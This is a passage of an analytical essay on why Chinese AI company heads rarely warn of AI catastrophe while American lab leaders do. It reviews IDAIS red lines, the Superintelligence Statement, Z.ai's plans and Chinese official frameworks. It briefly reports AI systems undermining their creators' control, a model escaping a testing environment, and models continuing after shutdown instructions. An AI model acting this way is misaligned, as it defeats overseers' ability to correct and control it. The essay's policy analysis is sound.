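The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and study the safety of the newest kinds of AI. The last promise, the one relevant here, commits them to looking into "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

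The phrase "uncontrollable element" is the closest the text comes to describing loss of control, but it could simply mean a faulty robot arm. The "unpredictable risks" in the preamble could include anything, and the text never mentions extinction or a threat to humanity. A company could keep all six promises even if its chief executive considered AI takeover science fiction.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* still called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. They are voluntary, but the think tank followed up by asking the companies to report on their safety teams and evaluation data by 15 March 2025. It also pointed them to the frameworks in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how they assess dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI compared the Chinese commitments with those that companies from several countries, including three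 from China, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The Seoul text puts more weight on deciding in advance which risks would be intolerable.

These signatures are good evidence that Chinese companies accept some duty to manage AI's risks, including risks that nobody has seen yet. They are weak evidence of what any executive believes, because a company can have many reasons to sign a text from a body close to its regulator. Nobody asked Liang Wenfeng or Robin Li to sign as individuals, as Altman and Amodei had done the year before.

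### Does nobody in China talk about doom?

Jensen Huang thinks that the Chinese record reflects a healthier attitude. At the All-In Summit, an American technology conference, he said that nobody in China talks about AI doom and that the Chinese have a much more realistic account of the technology, according to IThome. (IThome gave his words in Chinese, so the English may have been a little different.)

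Some Chinese scientists have warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, and Wasil and Durgin collected examples for their 2024 comparison. They quoted computer scientists at Peking University who thought that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, would by default end in catastrophe. They also quoted Fang Binxing, a network-security specialist at Guangzhou University, on AI systems that might harm people to protect themselves. Zeng Yi asked why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if it saw them as humans see ants.

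Such talk has continued since. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might come to threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist cited by jacquesthibs, thought this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Zhang Peng of Z.ai had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence almost a year before Huang spoke.

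Huang is partly right. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, described Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart, and reported that China had dismissed the September warnings as "fearmongering". His claim is also much closer to the truth if it means the heads of large companies, who are the people he is likely to meet, but it still goes too far. Xu allowed that Chinese developers might come to feel as the Americans do, which someone who considered the danger unrealistic would have no reason to say. Huang had good reason to prefer the simpler version because he wants the American industry to move as fast as it can.

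Wasil and Durgin's paper cannot settle the narrower claim about company heads, because it did not focus on them. In China they favoured officials and academics at institutions that advise the government. In the United States they favoured policymakers and people who had testified to Congress, which is why they included Amodei. None of the Chinese quotations come from anyone who was then running a company that trains large models. Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not show how common such views were, and they said their search was not systematic. They started with the Chinese term for AGI and then used terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment), so they might have missed an executive who expressed worry about 失控 (loss of control) at a product launch.

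This is the difficulty with any claim that a Chinese executive has said nothing. An empty search is evidence of silence only to the extent that the search would have found a statement if there were one. Let *p* be the chance, before looking, that a given executive has publicly warned of extinction, and *d* the chance that the search would find the warning. If the search finds nothing, the chance that he has made one anyway is:

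*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose that *p* is 30%. If the search would catch four out of five warnings, finding none lowers the chance to about 8%. If it would catch only three in ten, the chance is still about 23%. These numbers are illustrative, but the venue matters because it affects how likely the search is to catch a warning. A warning from Robin Li on a conference stage would reach the English-language press within a day, as Chen Deli's did. A remark to staff or investors might never become public, and the transcript of Liang's meeting took two months to come out.

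Very probably, none of these executives has run a public campaign of warnings like Musk's or Amodei's. It is much less certain that Yan Junjie and Liang Rubo have never mentioned extinction risk to anyone outside their companies. Share-listing documents would be worth checking next, since Anthropic's prospectus named existential risk, and Z.ai and MiniMax both had to describe their risks to investors before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Searching the Chinese versions for 失控 (loss of control) and 灭绝 (extinction) would show whether either company named those risks. It wouldn't show what the chief executives believed, because lawyers write most of the text.

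## The Chinese exceptions and where they spoke

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has signed two texts that treat AI as a possible threat to human survival. Chinese and Western scientists wrote the first in Beijing in March 2024, and the second is the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A few other people from Chinese AI companies have signed similar texts, and one former executive has cited human extinction in arguing for more safety research.

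### Five red lines

The Beijing text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings started in October 2023 by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Participants in the first meeting, near Oxford, agreed that AI may pose an existential risk, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Nobody then running a company that trains large models signed the meeting's statement.

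The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel by the Summer Palace in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues and takes no money from AI labs, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. Twenty-four people signed the resulting statement. Most were academics, but Zhang Peng signed as founder and chief executive of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Li Hang signed as ByteDance's head of research.

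IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The risks it has in mind come from misuse and loss of control, and could grow greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence. It then lists what no AI system should do, or in some cases be able to do:

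- Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
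- Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is capable of, so a company could cross one with a model that had never harmed anybody. The line on deception also protects the others, since testers can't rely on their results if a model can hide its abilities.

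Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

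Zhang and Li were thus asking their own employers for a great deal of money, but they did not promise that the employers would pay it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* pointed out that the statement had no binding requirements, so neither company had committed to any concrete measure. Concordia AI still considered the signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI.

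The Beijing statement is vaguer about extinction than the American one of 2023, because an existential risk could also be a permanent loss of control that everybody survives. It is much more specific about what might go wrong and who should prevent it. Someone could sign the 2023 statement and carry on as before without contradicting it, but a company head who signed the Beijing red lines would find it harder to reconcile them with trying to build a model that improves itself.

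The statement's English and Chinese titles also differ. The English title refers to red lines, while the Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, means roughly "Beijing international consensus on AI safety". Because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", a Chinese reader who saw only the title could take it for an agreement about data security.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Beijing start-up 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the discussion covered existential risk and the officials were enthusiastic. Lee is not on the list of signatories, and his attendance is poor evidence that he agreed with the meeting's conclusions.

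### Later signatures from Chinese companies

Li Hang is not a lab leader in the sense used here, since a head of research is neither a founder nor a chief scientist. ByteDance did not join the international safety commitments that Z.ai signed in Seoul two months later. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed a new safety department at ByteDance among its news items, though it is unclear whether the department is connected to Li's signature.

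Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, signed the next IDAIS statement, in Venice in September 2024. It described AI safety as a "global public good" and called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research into how to verify the safety claims of developers and states. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai company that trains large models, signed the statement from the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. According to that statement, some current AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

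By the end of 2025, three heads of Chinese companies that train large models had signed IDAIS statements. The signatory lists IDAIS published for those four meetings include no head of an American lab. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who was running the Center for AI Safety and advising xAI, signed in Shanghai.

The 2023 extinction statement has the opposite pattern, with fourteen American lab leaders and no Chinese ones. IDAIS mainly gathers scientists, and Sam Altman's absence from its meeting in Beijing does not show that he refused to take part, just as Robin Li's absence from a San Francisco nonprofit's list does not show that he refused to sign.

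### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". The statement soon had more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

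For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute recorded who had signed the statement at each of eight companies. Zhang Peng was the only company leader to sign. So Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had not signed. Six current employees of Anthropic had signed, along with five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI. The institute found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The index does not cover Microsoft or Nvidia.

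All the evidence that Zhang signed comes from the institute that collected the signatures. His identity needs some care because the statement gathered names through a public website and Peng Zhang is a common name. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the weeks after the launch, lists "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who had signed, along with Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI. The index also identifies Zhang as Z.ai's chief executive.

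The two records also differ on Meta. The newsletter mentions signatories from the company, but the index lists none. The index counts only current staff, so the Meta researchers may have since left.

Hardly anyone else seems to have noticed Zhang's signature. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* instead named Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as examples of Chinese signatories. MIRI's collection of Chinese warnings, updated in October 2026, quotes President Xi Jinping and several diplomats and professors, but no head of an AI company. MIRI wants to show that China takes the danger seriously, so it had good reason to include a chief executive who had asked for a ban.

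Still, the signature is probably genuine. Z.ai returned the institute's survey for the index, so its staff were in contact with the people publishing the claim and could easily have asked for a correction. But Zhang does not seem to have publicly explained why he signed.

If the signature is genuine, Zhang had endorsed a stronger demand by late 2025 than any of the five American chief executives. The 2023 extinction statement called only for governments and others to treat the risk as a priority. The pause letter that Musk signed in March 2023 comes closest to Zhang's demand. It would have stopped work already under way, but only for six months. The ban on superintelligence has no end date, though it would not have stopped work already under way in 2025.

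OpenAI came close to the same position a few weeks after the statement's release. In a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. This resembles the statement's first condition, but it covers only deployment, so a company could still build such a system. OpenAI also didn't say who would judge whether the system was under control, whereas the statement requires broad scientific agreement and public consent.

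The Americans moved closer to Zhang's position in 2026. Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed the July letter from lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Its only request to the American government was to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In September, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, with support from Altman and Musk. He still rejects a pause, so Zhang has probably still endorsed the strongest demand of any serving chief executive in this comparison.

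*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the September appeals to a wish to keep control of the market. Zhang could face a similar accusation, because a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies first, and Z.ai was behind them in 2025. But if he had wanted a commercial advantage from the ban, he would presumably have campaigned for it. Signing a list with tens of thousands of others, and apparently never mentioning it again, does little to hold back a rival.

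### Whether Z.ai's positions fit together

Three weeks before the statement came out, Zhang told reporters at the launch of a new model, GLM-4.6, that the idea of superintelligence was too vague to put a date on. Reuters quoted him as saying that AI might surpass humans "in one or several aspects" by 2030 but would probably still fall far short in many areas.

If that was his real view, the prohibition would have had no effect on Z.ai for years. Altman had predicted the week before that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, so by signing he would have been asking governments to forbid something his company might soon build. Zhang may therefore have been willing to sign because the prohibition would have affected him less, even if he was no more frightened than Altman.

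Zhang also wants to build AGI. In an interview with the investor site Xueqiu, probably from early 2026, he said that AGI had been Zhipu's goal since its first day. In the English version, Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he defines AGI by behaviour and describes one common view, that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. The statement would prohibit a much more capable system, one better than every human at nearly everything. So, on paper, he can pursue AGI and oppose superintelligence without contradiction.

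In practice the distance between them may be short, because today's models are far better at some tasks than at others. Suppose a model scores three times the human average in programming and half the average in planning. By the time developers have doubled its planning score, its programming will probably have improved too, perhaps beyond that of any human programmer. The first system to reach the human average at everything could be superhuman at many tasks, including building its successor.

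Tang Jie's internal letter of July 2026 makes the combination harder to defend. He told employees that Z.ai would put AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains, under a plan called "Touch High". "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The plan has four priorities:

1. Long tasks, so that AI can manage large and complex engineering projects.
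2. Autonomous agents that debate, collaborate, review code and allocate resources.
3. "Fully self training", in which AI systems produce new knowledge by playing against one another.
4. Safety governance, with constraints that scale up as the models become more capable.

The Standard translated the fourth as "ultimate security governance", and TechNode as "extreme safety governance", so the original presumably has 安全, which can mean either "security" or "safety". TechNode also reported that the letter singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its decisions, as a major direction for safety research. This suggests that Tang was worried at least partly about what the models might do. The Future of Life Institute says both Tang and Zhang have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, but it doesn't quote either.

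Self-training is the priority that conflicts most with the red lines Zhang signed in 2024, which forbid any system that can improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Z.ai's engineers could meet the approval requirement by approving every training run, but if the training is "fully" automatic, it isn't obvious what human assistance remains. No one enforces the red lines, so the company can decide for itself whether starting a run is enough human involvement to comply.

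The Seoul commitments are a simpler test because they involved publishing a document. The British and South Korean governments announced them at their AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories, which also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

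Z.ai had still not published one by the summer of 2026, well over a year after the deadline, according to the AI Safety Index. Amodei is also building the kind of technology he warns about, but Anthropic has published how it assesses dangerous capabilities.

In September 2026, however, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a company time to find problems before everyone has the model.

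Zhang's and Tang's statements are compatible if Z.ai intends to stop somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. The published accounts of Tang's letter don't indicate where that would be, and Tang, who regards anything short of the summit as failure, does not sound as if he has picked a place to stop. The missing framework counts against the company more heavily, because Z.ai could have written one without giving up AGI or settling what superintelligence means.

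### Two former heads

Zhang Hongjiang made the plainest remark about extinction of anyone who has run a Chinese technology company. He was chief executive of Kingsoft, a large software company, and later founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. He signed the first three IDAIS statements. In March 2024, the month of the Beijing meeting, he took part in a roundtable published by the Chinese media platform Intellectuals (知识分子).

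Zhang said there that at least 10 or 15% of AI research and development spending should go to safety and security because AI could lead to human extinction. By comparison, he said, makers of nuclear power equipment spent 95% of their research money on safety. He supported open-source AI, partly because outsiders can inspect it more easily, but wanted all future models to have a safety or security certificate.

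His percentage is low by the standard of his own comparison, and less than half of the one-third that he had just endorsed with the other IDAIS signatories. He may have thought that companies would accept no more. Concordia AI, which summarised the roundtable in English, considered his remarks that month probably his strongest public statements on the subject. He also spoke of possible global catastrophes from AI, and of red lines that it must not cross, at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign experts and business leaders.

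Ya-Qin Zhang, the former president of Baidu, has signed more of these texts than anyone else from Chinese industry. He signed the 2023 extinction statement, the Superintelligence Statement and all five IDAIS statements. The latest IDAIS statement, from London in 2026, concentrated on misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They mentioned loss of control among the broader challenges.

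Like Zhang Hongjiang, he has argued that a minimum share of research spending should go to safety. He helped found IDAIS, so his signatures are more than a courtesy to the organisers. But he had left Baidu before he first signed, and none of Baidu's current leaders has joined him in signing.

### The venues

The table lists where these men signed or spoke, including occasions when they discussed advanced AI without any warning of catastrophe.

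| When | Occasion | Convener | Language | Who | Shared text or own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS, near Oxford | Four scientists, two of them Chinese | English and Chinese | Zhang Hongjiang, Ya-Qin Zhang | Shared text |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Safe AI Forum and Beijing Academy of AI | English and Chinese | Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Zhang Hongjiang, Ya-Qin Zhang | Shared text |
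| March 2024 | Roundtable | Intellectuals, a Chinese media platform | Chinese | Zhang Hongjiang | Own words, on extinction |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | British and South Korean governments | English | Zhipu, as a company | Shared text |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Safe AI Forum and Berggruen Institute | English and Chinese | Tang Jie, Zhang Hongjiang, Ya-Qin Zhang | Shared text |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Safe AI Forum and two Shanghai research institutes | English and Chinese | Zhu Yibo, Ya-Qin Zhang | Shared text |
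| September 2025 | Launch of GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | Not reported | Zhang Peng | Own words, on when superintelligence might arrive |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement | Future of Life Institute | English | Zhang Peng, Ya-Qin Zhang | Shared text |
| Probably early 2026 | Interview | Xueqiu, a Chinese investor site | Chinese | Zhang Peng | Own words, mostly on technology and business |
| July 2026 | Letter to staff | Z.ai | Chinese | Tang Jie | Own words, on AGI and safety |

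In this table, serving heads of Chinese companies appear beside warnings of catastrophe only in texts shared by many people, on occasions that someone else convened. In their own words, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie talked mainly about building AGI. Only Zhang Hongjiang brought up extinction in his own words, and he no longer ran a company.

Language does not explain much of this pattern. IDAIS published its statements in Chinese as well as English and held two of its meetings in China, so a Chinese audience could see at least some of the warnings Zhang Peng signed. The Superintelligence Statement, an English text from an American organisation, was less likely to reach that audience.

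The American lab heads have also signed joint statements, but they have often written and spoken individually too. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that within two or three years AI might help people make biological weapons, and he has repeated his warnings in essays and on television. That year Altman wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would proceed as if the risks were existential. Hassabis has compared AI to nuclear energy in Time magazine and called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" in a filmed interview. Musk has spoken about the risks to senators, podcast hosts and investors.

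A signed statement is easier to pin down than Altman's jokes or Musk's shifting percentages, because its wording is exact and the signatory had time to read it. But it doesn't show which part of the text mattered to the signatory, or how likely he thinks the disaster is. Senators, journalists and podcast hosts have been able to ask Altman, Amodei and Musk such questions in hearings and interviews for years, and the answers have sometimes been awkward for the three men.

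Zhang Peng's long interview with Xueqiu was one such opportunity. The host, Fang Sanwen, asked whether people would lose their jobs as AI became more capable. Zhang replied that humans had never coexisted with anything like AI, but had survived earlier upheavals in which people feared for humanity. He thought AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution. Fang then moved on to the difference between human and machine intelligence, and the published conversation does not mention extinction or a ban on superintelligence.

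## Why the two records differ

There are at least six possible reasons why American lab leaders warn of catastrophe and Chinese ones rarely do. Several could be true at once, even for the same executive, but each would lead us to expect different people to speak up at different times.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Political limits on speech | Chinese media avoid the subject, and company heads speak once officials have |
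| Capability gap | Leaders become worried as their own models become dangerous, not before |
| Division of roles | Chinese scientists and officials warn, and company heads leave it to them |
| Founding purpose and incentives | Warnings depend more on the type of company than on the country |
| Sincere disagreement | Chinese company heads who discuss the danger play it down and give reasons |
| Artefact of evidence | The difference shrinks when people in both countries get the same question or invitation |

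### Political limits

Censorship, which most foreign readers will think of first, explains some of the difference. Reuters reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had been told not to deal with the media without approval. Under such a rule, Liang Wenfeng could hardly campaign publicly on any issue. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes a less direct pressure on Chinese developers, whose most immediate worry is usually a regulatory violation, especially over politically sensitive content, because it can put future business at risk. A company with that worry will find it hard to give priority to a catastrophe that may be years away.

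But the subject is not banned. Chinese officials have described AI escaping human control several times, in increasingly strong terms:

- In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, included the first explicit scenario. According to a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne, its drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.
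- In September 2025, the second version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to threats to human survival.
- In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes.
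- In September 2026, a national standards committee published TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its drafters wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might outrun human control. They wanted agreed rules on catastrophic risks, although they also called innovation the first priority.

The Chinese press also covers extinction risk, and a mainstream outlet could evidently print a p(doom) estimate, at least one from a foreigner. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Global Times report on the Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In October, The Paper published an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a foreign guest at a governance forum, titled *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20%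 chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). Miailhe attributed the 20% to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others.

It is less clear what Xi meant. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised it in January, but about future technologies in general. She was not sure that China's leaders share the Western worry about AI with the wrong goals, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An executive who wanted to repeat Xi's warning would have to guess which kind of control he meant.

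The timing doesn't fit a simple ban either. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines six months before the first official framework came out. Xi's speech did not lead to a wave of warnings from company heads, who by November were discussing recursive self-improvement as a goal.

Four months is a short time to judge by, though, and other officials were saying something different. The foreign ministry called the idea of a slowdown "fearmongering" in September, so an executive who echoed Amodei that month would have contradicted his own government. Political caution probably explains why Chinese company heads don't campaign, but not why they say so little even in the terms that Xi has used.

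### The capability gap

Eric Xu suggests that Chinese developers may not be far enough along to feel the risks. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, made a similar argument about the Chinese government. She wrote that while Chinese models lagged, officials thought rules for applications were enough and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. They have begun to talk about model safety more as Chinese models approach the frontier.

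The gap between Chinese and American models is real in at least one dangerous area, cyberattack capability. In July, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

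Two weeks later the research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment developed by the British institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) compared the case with those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. So when Xu spoke in September, a Chinese model had already done the kind of thing that was alarming Americans, although it was much worse at hacking than American models. Because outsiders reported the escape, it is unclear whether anybody at Moonshot had felt the risk in Xu's sense.

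The history of the American warnings is a bigger problem for Xu's argument. Legg, Musk and Altman were all talking about the danger by 2015, when no company had a model that could hold a conversation. The three chief executives signed the extinction statement when the best public model was GPT-4, which was far weaker than Kimi K3. If leaders' concern depended on how capable their own models were, the heads of Chinese companies in 2026 should be at least as worried as the Americans were in 2023. Zhang Peng signed his first warning when Z.ai was well behind.

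The gap explains the new urgency of 2026 better than it explains the older difference. Amodei said that recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind about speed. Xu's argument may also get a fairer test soon. Z.ai's Tang Jie told Musk on X in June that China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If Chinese labs catch up and their chief executives still don't talk about the risk as Amodei does, that will be evidence against Xu's argument.

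Being behind could also keep lab leaders quiet if they expect to rely on American safety work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They think American labs are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can build on that work. A chief executive who believed this could take the danger seriously and still see no need to talk about it. The plan is reasonable for methods that the Americans publish, but much less so for testing, because each company has to find out what its own model will do.

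### Scientists warn, companies sell

In China, most public warnings of catastrophe come from scientists and officials. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. At the same briefing, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". MIRI collected both remarks and others from a vice premier and several professors, but none from the head of a company.

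The Chinese system gives academics and company executives different roles, and a reason to keep to them. According to Johnson (2025), the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards for safety and ethics, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the leadership. A Tsinghua professor who warns about AI is therefore doing part of the job, while a chief executive who does so is giving unsolicited advice to the company's regulators.

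The best evidence comes from the heads of state-backed research labs, two of whom appear in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a nonprofit that was among the first organisations in China to build large language models. He signed the 2023 pause letter and has called for people to invest as much in dealing with the risks as they do in development. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees.

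Huang and Zhou don't fit the definition of a lab leader, since neither runs a company. But both run organisations that train models, under the same political system as Robin Li and Liang Wenfeng. Most of the remarks that Logogram cites were made to Chinese audiences, so they were not meant to impress foreigners. If censorship or weak models were enough to silence the head of a lab, Huang and Zhou would have been silent too. They differ from Li and Liang mainly in having a smaller commercial stake in AI.

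Still, a division of roles describes the pattern without fully explaining it. American professors also warn about extinction, and Altman and Amodei speak about it even though Geoffrey Hinton does too. Chinese companies do not leave the subject entirely to others either. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) mentioned companies among the drafters of the September framework, without naming them. Some of their employees thus worked on an official text about catastrophic risk, which suggests that the companies do not dismiss the whole subject.

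### What the companies were founded for

A comparison by country hides how much companies differ within each country. Sorting them by origin as well makes the puzzle smaller.

| | Started in order to build very advanced AI | Built on an older business |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI: leaders have often warned of catastrophe | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia: leaders mostly cautious or dismissive |
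| China | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax: two leaders of Z.ai have signed warnings | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei: leaders talk mainly of opportunity |

The right-hand column is much the same in both countries. Pichai's remark in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out would have been unsurprising from Pony Ma. All fourteen American lab leaders who signed the 2023 extinction statement belonged to the four companies in the top left: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI. Most of the difference to explain is therefore between those four and a handful of young Chinese companies.

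People who feared AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic and hired others who shared that fear. Altman co-founded OpenAI in the same year that he wrote his blog post about the danger. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Some of the companies' investors were also worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

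Incentives then kept the habit going. Warnings may help these companies recruit and sell, although this autumn's lawsuit shows that frankness also carries legal risk. Chinese companies face a very different market. Lee reports that the government's "AI+" plan aims for adoption of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials want to show progress towards these targets, so a company gains little by warning its customers about extinction risk.

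DeepSeek and Z.ai, in the bottom left of the table, are difficult to explain because they pursued AGI from early on, as OpenAI did, but their founders mostly haven't warned about it as Altman has. Wanting to build AGI evidently isn't enough to make founders warn about it. They probably also have to fear it to begin with. Nobody with that fear founded a large Chinese lab, perhaps partly because the fear spread through English-language forums such as LessWrong, where Legg published his estimate, and through the donors who read them.

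### Sincere disagreement

Chinese executives may think the danger is smaller. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans have always thought about AI in terms of AGI, so they interpret each safety incident or solved maths problem as a sign of how close AGI is. He said China's leadership doesn't start from AGI when it judges new evidence. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, said in what he called a hot take that the people building AI in the West are trying to bring about the science fiction they read when they were young.

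The disagreement is also technical. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect it to emerge suddenly, through software that improves itself. Robots are also the last step on the staircase that Liang described to his investors. Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably hope to notice trouble and stop. Qian suspects that each country's forecast reflects its resources, which in China means plenty of robot suppliers but too few chips.

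jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This fits Zhang Peng, who expected AI to outdo people in only a few respects by 2030. It fits Eddie Wu much less well, because he has named a superintelligence that improves itself as Alibaba's final goal.

Many people in China also trust the state to deal with a rogue AI. In The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo wrote that Beijing would probably shut the system down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. This confidence may be sincere, but it isn't well founded. The TC260 framework cites industry reports of models that kept working after their users told them to shut down. Chinese companies also publish models that people abroad can run on their own machines, and Beijing can't shut those copies down.

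Sincere disagreement is probably not the main reason, since it would have led Chinese company heads to rebut the American warnings. Jack Ma did so in 2019, but his successors have mostly not addressed the subject, and Xu granted that the Americans might be seeing something real. The most forceful denials on record come from Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang, who both worked for American companies.

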